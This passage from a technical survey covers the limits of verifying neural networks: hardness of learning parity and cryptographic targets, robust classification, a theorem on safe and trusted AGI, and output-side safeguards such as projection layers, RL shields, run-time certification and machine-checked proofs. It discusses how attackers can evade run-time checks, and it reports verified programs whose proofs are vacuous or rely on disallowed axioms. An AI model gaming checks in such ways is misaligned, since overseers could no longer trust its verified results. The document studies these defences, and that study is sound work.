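The published figures make progress look clearer than it is. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods by a single trained network each. Developers can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, or the reverse, by changing settings such as α. For example, at 2/255 De Palma's method has higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT (81.55 against 79.21 per cent) but lower certified accuracy (64.60 against 65.08 per cent).

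One study gave each method the same budget of 300 automatically chosen settings per task and kept every result that no other setting beat on both standard and certified accuracy. Some older methods improved greatly. For CROWN-IBP, a hybrid of straight-line and interval bounds, standard accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255 rose from 67.60 to 76.33 per cent, and certified accuracy rose from 57.11 to 60.94 per cent. Part of the apparent advantage of newer methods therefore came from better tuning.

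Plain interval training, which dates from 2018, reached a certified accuracy of 35.35 per cent at 8/255, within half a point of AD-CERT's 35.84. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress for such larger changes has stalled. On TinyImageNet, retuning raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from 27.73 to 30.67 per cent. That is above AD-CERT's 28.19, with almost the same standard accuracy. This undermines the claim that AD-CERT has the best result on that task, but it does not settle which method is better, because the two papers used different code and AD-CERT did not receive the same amount of tuning.

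Long verification times added little to these comparisons. On CIFAR-10, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the set of best results unchanged, while the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers train networks that take little compute to verify, instead of raising time limits to verify a few more images.

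Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main results to keep them comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search, choosing settings on images set aside from the training data. Every method did worse at 2/255, and nearly all did worse at 8/255. The individual proofs remain valid, since each covers a particular image and its permitted changes. But the percentage of test images with a proof overestimates how often the verifier will succeed on new ones.

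## When the task itself is hard

Better bounds and faster verifiers help only if some θ meets the specification and training can find it. For some tasks, at least one of these conditions fails whatever network the developer chooses. An efficient learner may not be able to learn enough from examples, the right answers may take too long to compute, or checking an answer may be hard.

### Finding a hidden parity

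Suppose each input is a list of 40 random bits, and someone has secretly chosen a subset of the positions. The label is the parity of the bits in those positions, which is 1 if they contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. There are 2⁴⁰ possible subsets, or about 1.1 × 10¹², and the learner must identify the chosen one from labelled examples.

A small network can compute any of these functions. It adds up the chosen bits, and 40 ReLUs turn the total into a zigzag that is 1 at every odd total and 0 at every even one. But finding such a network by training can be hard. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLUs on parities of n bits. The task became harder as n grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

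In this task, a guess with only one position wrong predicts no better than chance. For example, the parities of positions {1, 2} and {1, 3} agree exactly when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which happens for half of all inputs. The parities of any two different subsets also agree on half of all inputs.

The gradient is uninformative for the same reason. Write the label as h(x) = +1 or −1, and let g(x) be the rate at which the network's output changes with one of its weights. For the squared loss ½(f(x) − h(x))², the derivative with respect to this weight is the average of (f(x) − h(x)) · g(x). The hidden subset affects only the average of h(x) · g(x). Since the 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these averages, added up over all subsets, equal the average of g(x)². For a randomly chosen subset, the expected square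 is therefore

> (average of g(x)²) / 2ⁿ.

If n = 40 and g(x) is around 1, the part of the derivative that depends on the subset is typically about one millionth. An average over N random examples has a sampling error of roughly 1/√N, so detecting this part takes about 10¹² examples, which is about as many as there are subsets. The proof makes no assumption about the network's structure, so adding layers or units doesn't solve the problem.

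Learning can be hard even without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of small multiplications and can also represent every parity. If such a network can represent the target, every local minimum is a best solution, provided its parameters are the smallest that compute the same function. But when the target is the parity of all n bits, the loss is extremely flat around a half-learned solution. Moving a small distance r away from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For 32 bits and r = 0.1, that is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant.

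### What the parity argument leaves open

The gradient argument does not apply to every form of gradient descent. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved more generally that if any algorithm can learn a task in polynomial time, some network can also learn it by gradient descent on one example at a time. The network's starting weights are designed to make training imitate the other algorithm, and the designer doesn't need to know the target function. This construction no longer works when each step uses a gradient averaged over a large batch, with a little noise added. Gradient descent can then learn random parities of k bits only if k stays fixed as n grows.

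Small subsets are much easier. There are only 9,880 ways to choose three positions out of 40. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that researchers conjecture a minimum training time for fully connected networks with ordinary random starting weights. For a subset of k positions out of n, with k ≥ 2, the number of training steps would grow at least in proportion to n^(k−1). When n = 40, n^(k−1) is 1,600 for k = 3 and 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for k = 10.

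The strongest reply is that parity is easy for an algorithm that does not use gradients. Suppose the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 0 and 1. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the subset and 0 if not. Counting modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0, the examples give

> s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 0, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. Given 50 random examples, this method, called Gaussian elimination, has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of identifying which of 40 positions are in the subset, and it takes a computer a fraction of a second. The difficulty of learning parity with gradient methods is therefore a weakness of those methods and does not prove that the task is hard for all algorithms.

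Gaussian elimination works only if every label is correct. If the third label above changes from 1 to 0, the solution changes from {1} to {2, 3}. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that the best known algorithm takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps when a constant share of the labels is wrong. Cryptographers use this problem, called learning parity with noise, as a basis for encryption.

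Extra information can make parity learnable by gradient descent. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) describes two ways to provide it. The first is to skew the inputs. Suppose each bit is +1 or −1, with an average of ½, and the label is the product of three chosen bits. Multiplying the label by a chosen bit leaves a product of two bits, which averages ¼, while multiplying it by any other bit gives a product of four, which averages only 1/16. This difference distinguishes the chosen bits from the rest. The second is to let a transformer work in steps. With eight chosen bits, for example, it can compute the parities of pairs, then of fours, then of all eight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw a similar effect with images. When the label was the parity of several pictures' individual labels, training was much faster if it also used the individual labels.

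Transformers without such steps also have trouble with parity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) discusses earlier work in which transformers could represent parity but struggled to learn it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) reviews a result showing that some simplified transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot even represent parity for all input lengths.

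### Networks that hide a secret key

Cryptography provides learning tasks for which nobody knows a fast algorithm of any kind. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish its outputs from coin flips. An efficient learner that predicted the function's outputs on new inputs better than chance could distinguish them. So if a small network can compute the function, with the key stored in its weights, no efficient algorithm can learn that network from examples.

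These results hold even for improper learning, in which the learner may return any efficient program that predicts well. A larger network therefore doesn't help, although it does help when fitting a finite data set.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example. A halfspace is all the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, and the label is 1 if an input lies in every halfspace in a given set. When each input has n coordinates and there are n^ε halfspaces, for any constant ε above 0, learning this function is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For 10,000 coordinates and ε = ½, this means 100 halfspaces. However, the result allows an unfavourable distribution of inputs, which real data need not resemble.

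Learning a neural network can be hard even when the inputs are convenient. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) shows this for Gaussian inputs and ReLU networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output, even after small random noise is added to all the weights. The result depends on an assumption about a generator proposed by Oded Goldreich. The generator takes a secret string of n bits and a public list of random groups of k positions in that string, and computes one output bit from each group with a fixed rule. The assumption is that, for a suitable rule, no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish n^s of these output bits from coin flips, where s can be any constant above 1. For n = 1,000 and s = 1.5, that is about 31,600 bits. In the learning task, the groups are the inputs, the output bits are the labels, and the network's weights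 contain the secret string.

With one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs help much more. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for any sum of k ReLUs with positive coefficients and no bias terms. Because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the algorithm can estimate the linear part and subtract it, leaving a sum of absolute values. It then roughly estimates the direction of each important term, improves these estimates in rounds, and solves a convex problem to find the coefficients. Earlier algorithms either took more than polynomial time or needed strong assumptions about the weights.

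Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, claims that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn under a more basic assumption, when the inputs are drawn uniformly from a finite grid and the labels contain no noise. An efficient learner would yield fast quantum algorithms for the hardest instances of two standard lattice problems, so the assumption concerns worst cases rather than a particular random generator. Exhaustive search could still find the secret from a modest number of examples. The paper is a new single-author preprint with a very long proof. One central theorem has a computer-checked version, but AI wrote the code, and Qian did not check that the formal proof follows the written one. The earlier results don't depend on this paper.

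*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that all such theorems need some unproven assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. Cryptographic assumptions may be stronger than necessary, because they produce targets that are hard on average, while an ordinary hardness result needs only one hard target for each learner. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives some lower bounds from NP-hardness instead, but only by also counting the examples the learner uses.

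### Robust classifiers that training cannot find

A task can be easy to learn in the ordinary sense and still hard to learn robustly. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) first asked whether too little data could explain this. If a finite set of candidates includes a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to find a good one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, because a bad candidate soon fails on some of the examples. With 2ⁿ candidates, the number of examples needed is proportional to n, but trying every candidate takes 2ⁿ steps.

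Bubeck and his co-authors then constructed a task for which this gap matters. A simple linear rule separates the two classes, but small perturbations of the input make it fail. A robust classifier has to use a difference that lies in a few secret directions of a high-dimensional space, where both classes closely resemble Gaussian noise. They proved that any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many averages, even if each one is exponentially precise. This result covers many common methods, including standard versions of gradient descent. It does not cover Gaussian elimination, but they noted in 2018 that the only known ways around such limits involved linear equations like those for parity, and their task is not of that kind.

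In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) obtained hardness against all efficient algorithms from cryptography. A task of this type works as follows:

1. To make an example with label b, choose a random string r and compute one bit F(r) with a pseudorandom function F, using a secret key.
2. Let t be F(r) if b = 0, and the opposite bit if b = 1.
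3. The input is b itself, followed by r and t in an error-correcting code, which lets a reader recover them after some of the bits have changed.

An ordinary classifier only has to read the first bit, but an attacker can set that bit to 0 in every input, which forces the classifier to use the rest. Someone with the key can decode r and t, compute F(r) and compare it with t, which reveals b even if the attacker has also damaged part of the code. Without the key, working out b means predicting F on a new string, which no efficient learner can do any better than by guessing. Degwekar and colleagues proved that such tasks exist, with robust classifiers that tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits. Their proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is the minimal assumption in cryptography.

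The attacker in this example has an advantage because the first bit is useful and fragile. A developer who knew the structure of the task would ignore that bit, but would still need the key, which more adversarial training does not supply.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) explores how defenders can sometimes use cryptography too. Marro and Lombardi describe a scheme in which every legitimate input must carry a valid digital signature. An attacker with limited computing power cannot forge a signature for an altered input, so the system can reject that input. The scheme suits inputs from a known sender better than photographs from a street camera.

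### Answers that no small network can compute

No amount of training helps if no network of reasonable size can compute the right answers. Suppose a network has to decide whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable. If a network whose size grows polynomially with the size of the formula were right on every formula, running it would solve NP-complete problems quickly.

If the weights have a limited number of digits, this would mean that every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of logic gates with a separate design for each input length. It would not quite prove P = NP, because the developer might need exponential time to find the weights and could use a different network for each input length. Theorists still consider polynomial-size circuits for all of NP very unlikely. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that their existence would collapse the hierarchy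 of complexity classes above NP to its second level, Σ₂ᵖ.

Conversely, as Abbe and Sandon recall, any function that a program can compute in T steps has a network of size at most proportional to T². The limit therefore applies to any fast method, not just to networks. It concerns how network size grows as formulas get longer, so it does not rule out a large network that handles every formula up to some practical size.

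A network that is allowed to abstain can avoid all errors. For example, it could try a fixed list of assignments, answer "satisfiable" if one works, and otherwise answer "don't know". But it would be useless if it abstained too often, and NP-hardness still limits how many formulas it can settle. Unless NP has polynomial-size circuits, a polynomial-size network that never errs must abstain on infinitely many formulas. If it abstained on only finitely many, adding a stored table of their answers would give a polynomial-size network that settles every formula.

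This does not determine how often the network abstains on the formulas people actually use. It might answer 99 per cent of them. For a task that is hard on average, however, there is a strict limit. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and no efficient system is right on more than 51 per cent of random inputs. If a system answers a share c of them without error, one can replace each "don't know" with a coin flip and be right on a share

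> c + (1 − c)/2 = ½ + c/2.

This can be at most 0.51, so c is at most 0.02, and the system has to abstain on at least 98 per cent of inputs.

Requiring robustness can create this problem in a task that is otherwise easy. Degwekar and colleagues constructed tasks in which a fragile part of the input reveals the label, but the only robust way to find the label is to compute a function that is hard on average. A robust classifier exists, but it is too slow to use. Unlike in the previous example, no secret key would make it fast.

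### The cost of checking an answer

So far, the specification φ has been easy to check once the right answer is known. For some specifications, finding the right answer to each input requires a search. For example, a network might receive scheduling requests and state whether a valid timetable exists. Checking a proposed timetable is quick, but finding a valid one can be NP-hard.

The difficulty of finding a counterexample depends on which error φ forbids. If the network must not wrongly answer "impossible", a counterexample is a request together with a valid timetable, which is easy to check, so finding one is an NP problem. If the network must not wrongly answer "possible", a counterexample is a request for which every timetable fails, and finding one has the "exists, for all" form of Σ₂ᵖ. Choosing θ so that no such counterexample exists adds another alternation, because there must be a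 θ such that, for every request to which the network answers "possible", a valid timetable exists.

Complexity theorists arrange these forms in the polynomial hierarchy, with P at level 0, NP at level 1, Σ₂ᵖ at level 2, and one more alternation at each further level. Marro and Lombardi proved that if evaluating a classifier is at level n, deciding whether a nearby input changes its label is at most at level n + 1. The possible extra level comes from having to guess the nearby input before evaluating the classifier on it. For an ordinary ReLU classifier, evaluation is at level 0 and the attack problem is at level 1, as described earlier. Attacking a classifier is not always harder than evaluating it, though. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label cannot be attacked, however long it takes to compute that label.

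A specification that depends on events in the world cannot be placed in this hierarchy until someone makes it precise. Suppose two people ask a chatbot the same question about a medicine, and one of them has a dangerous allergy but doesn't mention it. The same answer could be safe for one and harmful for the other, and no function of the question alone can account for this difference. The chatbot can ask about allergies or give an answer that is safe for both, but the developer must first decide that φ requires this.

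If φ depends on human judgement, people have to evaluate it. At ten seconds per answer, a million judgements take about 116 days of continuous work, and the judges may disagree or miss delayed effects. A developer can train a second network to imitate the judges and use its output as φ. Like the keyword described earlier, that output is only a proxy, and making it match human judgement on every input is another learning problem. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) mentions that formally specifying safety objectives can be difficult, but treats this as separate from the limitation it proves.

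### Safety, trust and general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a limitation for tasks whose specifications are completely precise. They use these definitions:

- An AI system receives an instance of a task and either answers it or abstains.
- The system is safe if it never gives a false answer.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system also solves that instance with a probability above zero.

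They prove that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI in this sense. One of their tasks is to decide whether a computer program always stops, and the system may answer yes, no or "don't know".

In the simplest version of the proof, the AI system A always finishes and gives the same output each time. Let G be a program that runs A to determine whether G stops. If A outputs yes, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops immediately. A yes would be false, so a safe A never outputs it, and G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof and know that G stops, but A can never output yes for G, so it fails on an instance that people can solve. A longer version of the proof covers systems that use randomness or might never finish. Similar arguments apply to planning and to deciding whether one point in a network of connections can be reached from another.

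The difficulty remains even with a time limit. For every limit T, there is a program that does not stop within T steps, but a safe and trusted system must answer "don't know" if it runs for less than about T steps. People can prove that the program does not stop within the limit, and their proof stays short as T grows. Panigrahy and Sharan also weaken the safety requirement, so that the system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true values. Even then, some program stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but a system that meets this weaker standard and always finishes abstains on it.

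How much this matters depends heavily on the paper's definition of AGI, which disqualifies a system for a single failure, even if it solves every other problem people can solve. The paper acknowledges that its result concerns worst cases and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. It also suggests, more speculatively, that programs that call a general-purpose AI system about themselves may not be far-fetched.

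The definition of trust also lets people assume that A is safe, and they use this assumption to prove that G stops. A cannot use it in the same way. A could add a correct note that G stops if A is safe, but its official answer would still have to be "don't know". A second trusted system could answer yes about G, but it would fail on a program written about itself. The same construction works for people. If a program asks Alice whether it will stop and then does the opposite of what she says, Bob may be able to predict what it does, but Alice cannot give it a correct answer. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans reason better than machines in general.

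A system that abstains on G can be safe, trusted and very capable, so the theorem does not show that safe AI is impossible. But the system cannot keep a perfect record while answering every question that people can settle.

### Whether natural tasks resemble the hard ones

Most of the tasks above contain a secret that someone put there to defeat the learner, but classifying photographs of animals probably does not involve one. Degwekar and colleagues made this intuition precise by proving that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn, then one can use the task to build one-way functions, and hence encryption with a shared secret key. If the task also has some additional natural properties, one can use it to build a weak form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a key can read it. They would be very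 surprised if ordinary image classification produced either kind of encryption. They suggest that for natural tasks with a robust classifier, there may be an efficient way to find it that researchers have not discovered yet.

This optimism has limits because their theorem counts a task as hard to learn only if one efficient attacker can reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 labels would give 10 per cent accuracy. The teachers in the previous section did far better than that under strong attacks, so CIFAR-10 is not hard in this sense for changes of the sizes tested there. But the theorem does not exclude a task on which training stalls at 40 per cent even though a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy exists.

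On natural tasks, a network also seems able to improve before it has learned the whole rule. A patch of fur in a photograph already makes "dog" more likely, whereas knowing only some of the chosen bits in a parity provides no information about the label. Furman and colleagues cite work by Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz that uses a condition on such partial information, called local correlation, to separate learnable logical circuits from parities. It is still not known which property makes most practical tasks learnable.

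Learning can be hard even when the data are low-dimensional. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) extends cryptographic hardness results to data that lie on a low-dimensional surface, as researchers often assume natural images do. The labels can still depend on a hidden rule.

Evidence about natural data supports a universal guarantee only if that data matches the permitted inputs. A classifier for factory parts may only receive pictures of those parts, but a language model receives whatever its users type, which can include an encrypted message, a satisfiability formula with 300 variables or a program that refers to the model itself. If the guarantee covers every prompt, X includes these inputs, however rare they are. A specification that demands a correct answer to each of them may be impossible for any practical network to meet. A specification that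 also accepts "don't know" avoids this particular obstacle.

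## Guarantees placed outside the learned parameters

A developer can also leave the network unverified and pass its raw output through a fixed component that releases only permitted outputs. If the component works correctly, the guarantee holds for any θ that training finds, so nobody has to check the network on every input, and the developer can train it mainly for performance. The difficulty is then in building the component, which needs an exact description of the permitted outputs and a fast way to find or recognise one.

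### Projecting the output

Suppose a network sets the speed of a robot that drives towards a wall. At a distance of d metres, the speed v must not exceed d/2 metres per second. A final layer can enforce this limit by computing

> v = r − ReLU(r − d/2),

where r is the network's raw output. At 4 metres the limit is 2. A raw output of 1.5 passes through unchanged, and a raw output of 3 becomes 3 − 1 = 2. The limit shrinks as the robot approaches, so the robot slows down and never reaches the wall. Control engineers call a quantity like d, which must stay positive and may shrink only at a limited rate, a control barrier function.

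For several outputs, collected in a list y, the same idea works with a limit on a weighted sum, a · y ≤ b. The nearest permitted point to the raw output r is

> y = r − (a/‖a‖²) · ReLU(a · r − b),

where a and b may depend on the input. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend this to several weighted sums at once. Each row of a matrix A defines one sum, and the lists l and h give the lower and upper limits:

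> y = r + A⁺ · [ReLU(l − Ar) − ReLU(Ar − h)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Multiplying A by A⁺ gives the identity matrix, so the correction moves each sum that breaks a limit exactly onto that limit and leaves the other sums unchanged. Suppose the first of two motors may use at most 1 kilowatt and both together at most 2, and the network proposes 1 and 3. The layer keeps the first motor at 1 and cuts the second to 1. The nearest permitted choice would be 0 and 2, but the layer's formula gives its answer without a search.

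Min and Azizan prove that their layer, which forces outputs into a permitted set, does not make the network less capable. If plain networks can approximate every function in some class, networks with the layer can approximate every function in that class that respects the limits. This holds in the robot example because the desired speed at 4 metres is at most 2, so reducing a raw output of 3 to 2 brings it closer to the desired speed. With several limits, the correction can increase the error, but only by a bounded factor.

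This theorem shows that good parameters exist, but it does not guarantee that training will find them. The layer can even hinder training. When the raw speed is above the limit, a small change to the raw speed does not affect the final speed, so that example contributes nothing to the gradient.

Min and Azizan tested the layer on a simulated vehicle that had to pass two elliptical obstacles while keeping a control objective low. The table compares the layer with a plain network, a network trained with a penalty for violations, and a conventional controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step.

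| Controller | Cost of the route | Largest violation | Computing time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 ms |
| Network with penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 ms |
| Network with HardNet layer | 519 | 0 | 2.71 ms |
| Conventional controller | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |

The layer removed all violations, but its cost was 8 per cent higher than the penalty method's. It took about twelve times as long to run as the plain network, and training took 44 per cent longer. The safety conditions required more than avoiding a collision, so a violation did not necessarily mean the vehicle hit something.

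### Empty and uncomputable sets

HardNet's guarantee assumes that at least one permitted output exists for every input. Suppose the robot is 4 metres from the wall and must also drive at 3 metres per second or more to stay ahead of a vehicle behind it. Its speed must now be at least 3 and at most 2, which is impossible. If the raw output is 2.5, the formula adds 0.5 for one limit and subtracts 0.5 for the other, so it returns 2.5, which breaks both limits, and gives no warning. The developer therefore has to prove that the limits never conflict. This proof must also cover every input, but it concerns only the limits, which are usually much simpler than the network.

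The formula also requires the rows of A to be independent, so there can be no more weighted sums than outputs. When there are more, or when the permitted set is convex but curved, Min and Azizan suggest running an optimisation solver for each input. Non-convex sets are harder to handle. If a vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not drive through it, a tiny change in the raw output can switch the nearest permitted direction from one side to the other. If the permitted outputs are valid timetables, projecting onto them is at least as hard as finding a valid timetable, the problem described earlier.

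In image recognition, computing the permitted set is the whole task, so a layer that could do it would replace the network.

Even a correct projection controls only the layer's output, and whether that output is safe depends on how accurately the system models the world. If the robot's sensor overestimates every distance by 1 metre, the layer still allows a speed of half a metre per second when the robot touches the wall.

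### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield checks the agent's actions against a model of the environment and blocks those that are too dangerous according to the model. The model is usually a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability of each next state.

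*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. A pre-shield offers the agent only the actions whose risk is within a chosen threshold. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if its risk is too high, for instance with braking. If every action exceeds the threshold, the paper's pre-shield allows the least risky ones, so the agent can continue but at a risk above the threshold.

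A threshold for each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose a robot slips off an icy bridge in 2 per cent of crossings, and the threshold is 5 per cent. The shield allows every crossing, because the robot could stop safely afterwards. But a robot that crosses 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of falling.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget for the total probability of failure. If each crossing has a 0.02 chance of failure and the robot starts with a budget of 0.05, a successful first crossing leaves (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.031, and a successful second leaves about 0.011. A third crossing needs 0.02, so the shield does not allow the robot simply to cross again.

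This calculation depends on the figure of 2 per cent being accurate. If the robot slips in 6 per cent of crossings, the first crossing already breaks the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use samples to estimate a range for each probability, and build a shield that works for every value in the range. After ten crossings without a slip, the best single estimate is zero, but a standard 95 per cent range extends to 31 per cent. After 20,000 crossings without a slip, it extends to only 0.02 per cent. Because no sample can prove that an event is impossible, the method also assumes either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for each.

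They tested the method on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, including a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. They chose the ranges so that, with 95 per cent confidence, all of them were correct at once. Whenever the method could build a shield, the shield met the required safety level. Shields based on single estimates often fell below that level when samples were few, although their agents often earned high rewards. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measured rates.

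A shield removes the need to analyse the network, even when the network runs in a loop for a long time, because the analysis covers a model of the environment instead. That model can become very large, since thirty yes/no features already give about a billion states. Developers therefore keep only the features that matter for safety, and the guarantee no longer holds if they leave out an important one.

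Some recent shields do not need a complete model. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurately a learned function, called a backup critic, estimates risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues train a critic to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely, and report considerably safer training than with a shield that checks single steps. A learned critic brings back part of the original difficulty, because a strict guarantee requires a bound on the critic's error.

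### Certifying each input as it arrives

Image recognition lacks such a model, but a system can still check whether small changes to the picture would change its answer. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack method adds this check at run time and leaves the classifier f unchanged. For each input x, the system runs an exact search for an input within distance ε of x that f labels differently. If the search finds one, the system flags x and passes it to a person or a slower classifier. Otherwise it returns f(x).

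Suppose f gives the label A to numbers below 0.5 and B to all others, and ε is 0.1. An attacker changes 0.43 to 0.52 to obtain the label B. The check on 0.52 finds 0.43, which is within 0.1 and has the label A, so the system flags the altered input. This works for every classifier and every attack of size up to ε, because the original input is always within ε of the altered one, where the search is certain to find it.

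The guarantee does not ensure that f was right to begin with or prevent an attacker from causing flags. For example, the system accepts 0.35 but flags it after a shift to 0.42. An attacker can therefore use a small perturbation to stop the system from answering, but not to change its answer.

Larger perturbations can succeed. In the example, the attacker can move 0.43 to 0.65, where the system returns B because every input between 0.55 and 0.75 has that label. In general, the attacker needs an input with the wrong label whose whole neighbourhood shares that label. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such an input exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU classifiers.

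In robust training, the defender's problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete because the defender must choose the parameters before the attack. With Counter-Attack, the attacker chooses first, so the defender only has to search the neighbourhood of a fixed input, which is an NP problem. The attacker must find an input that evades this search. As with the earlier results, the hardness applies to the worst case. Marro and Lombardi expect that fooling the system is easy in practice when the attacker may use perturbations much larger than ε, as in the one-dimensional example.

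The defender must do extra computation on every input to get this advantage. Marro and Lombardi tested nine small networks per collection of pictures, so the 45,000 hours of processor time mentioned earlier come to roughly one hour per picture and network, including the quick attacks and test runs. They computed the exact distance to the nearest input with a different label, which is more than Counter-Attack needs, but even a much faster version could hardly keep up with a camera that sends one picture per second.

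Replacing the exact search with a faster one keeps only half of the guarantee. If a quick attack finds a nearby input with a different label, the flag is justified, but the attack may miss such inputs. With a sound but incomplete verifier, every accepted input is safe from small changes, but the system may flag many robust inputs. A system that required such a proof for De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher, described earlier, would flag almost every picture. Run-time certification therefore still benefits from training that makes networks easier to verify. Randomised smoothing also certifies inputs as they arrive and scales much further, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to an altered classifier.

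### Answers that come with a proof

For some tasks, the network can output evidence that its answer is correct. If the answer is that a valid timetable exists, the network can output the timetable, and a short program can check it against every requirement. The system releases the answer only if the check succeeds, so every released answer is correct even if the network is badly trained or deceptive. The network may still fail to find an answer, so the check does not guarantee that the system is useful.

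The same approach works for computer programs. A language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification on every permitted input, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the result. Large networks are hard to verify partly because nobody designed them to be easy to analyse. The model can, however, write a program that is easy to analyse, and the checker does not have to find the proof.

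Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models formal specifications in three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, while Lean relies more on steps supplied by whoever writes the proof. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the error messages between attempts. Together, the models solved 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single model in each language solved 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 per cent respectively. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

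Success rates in Lean have risen quickly since then. On Verina, a collection of 189 Lean tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 15.3 per cent in the 2025 study. According to *P³* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8 per cent with ordinary Lean tools, and 74.6 per cent when it planned the program and the proof together. The two studies gave the models different tools, so the improvement is not due to the newer model alone.

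*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that current agents solve between 93 and 100 of 100 selected tasks without special tools. One configuration solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 when its proofs had to avoid disallowed axioms (an axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof). A developer who relies on such a proof therefore has to check which axioms it uses as well as whether Lean accepts it.

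### Errors in the specification

A proof is only useful if the specification describes what people want. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plotting program that cut off part of a histogram. Its specification for the repair requires the plot's frame to contain every point and each of the frame's sides to touch a point. Without the second condition, a program could satisfy the specification with a frame a thousand times too large.

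Even specialists often make such mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming tasks with human-written reference specifications, and found arguable errors in 80 of them. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. On tasks with sound specifications, the best system wrote a correct specification, program and proof in up to 96.2 per cent of cases, compared with one task out of 161 in the original CLEVER study.

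In a small sample of successful results that Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes components whose stated guarantees did not refer to any function or condition defined in the specification. These components passed Dafny's checks with valid proofs, but the proofs did not establish the intended property.

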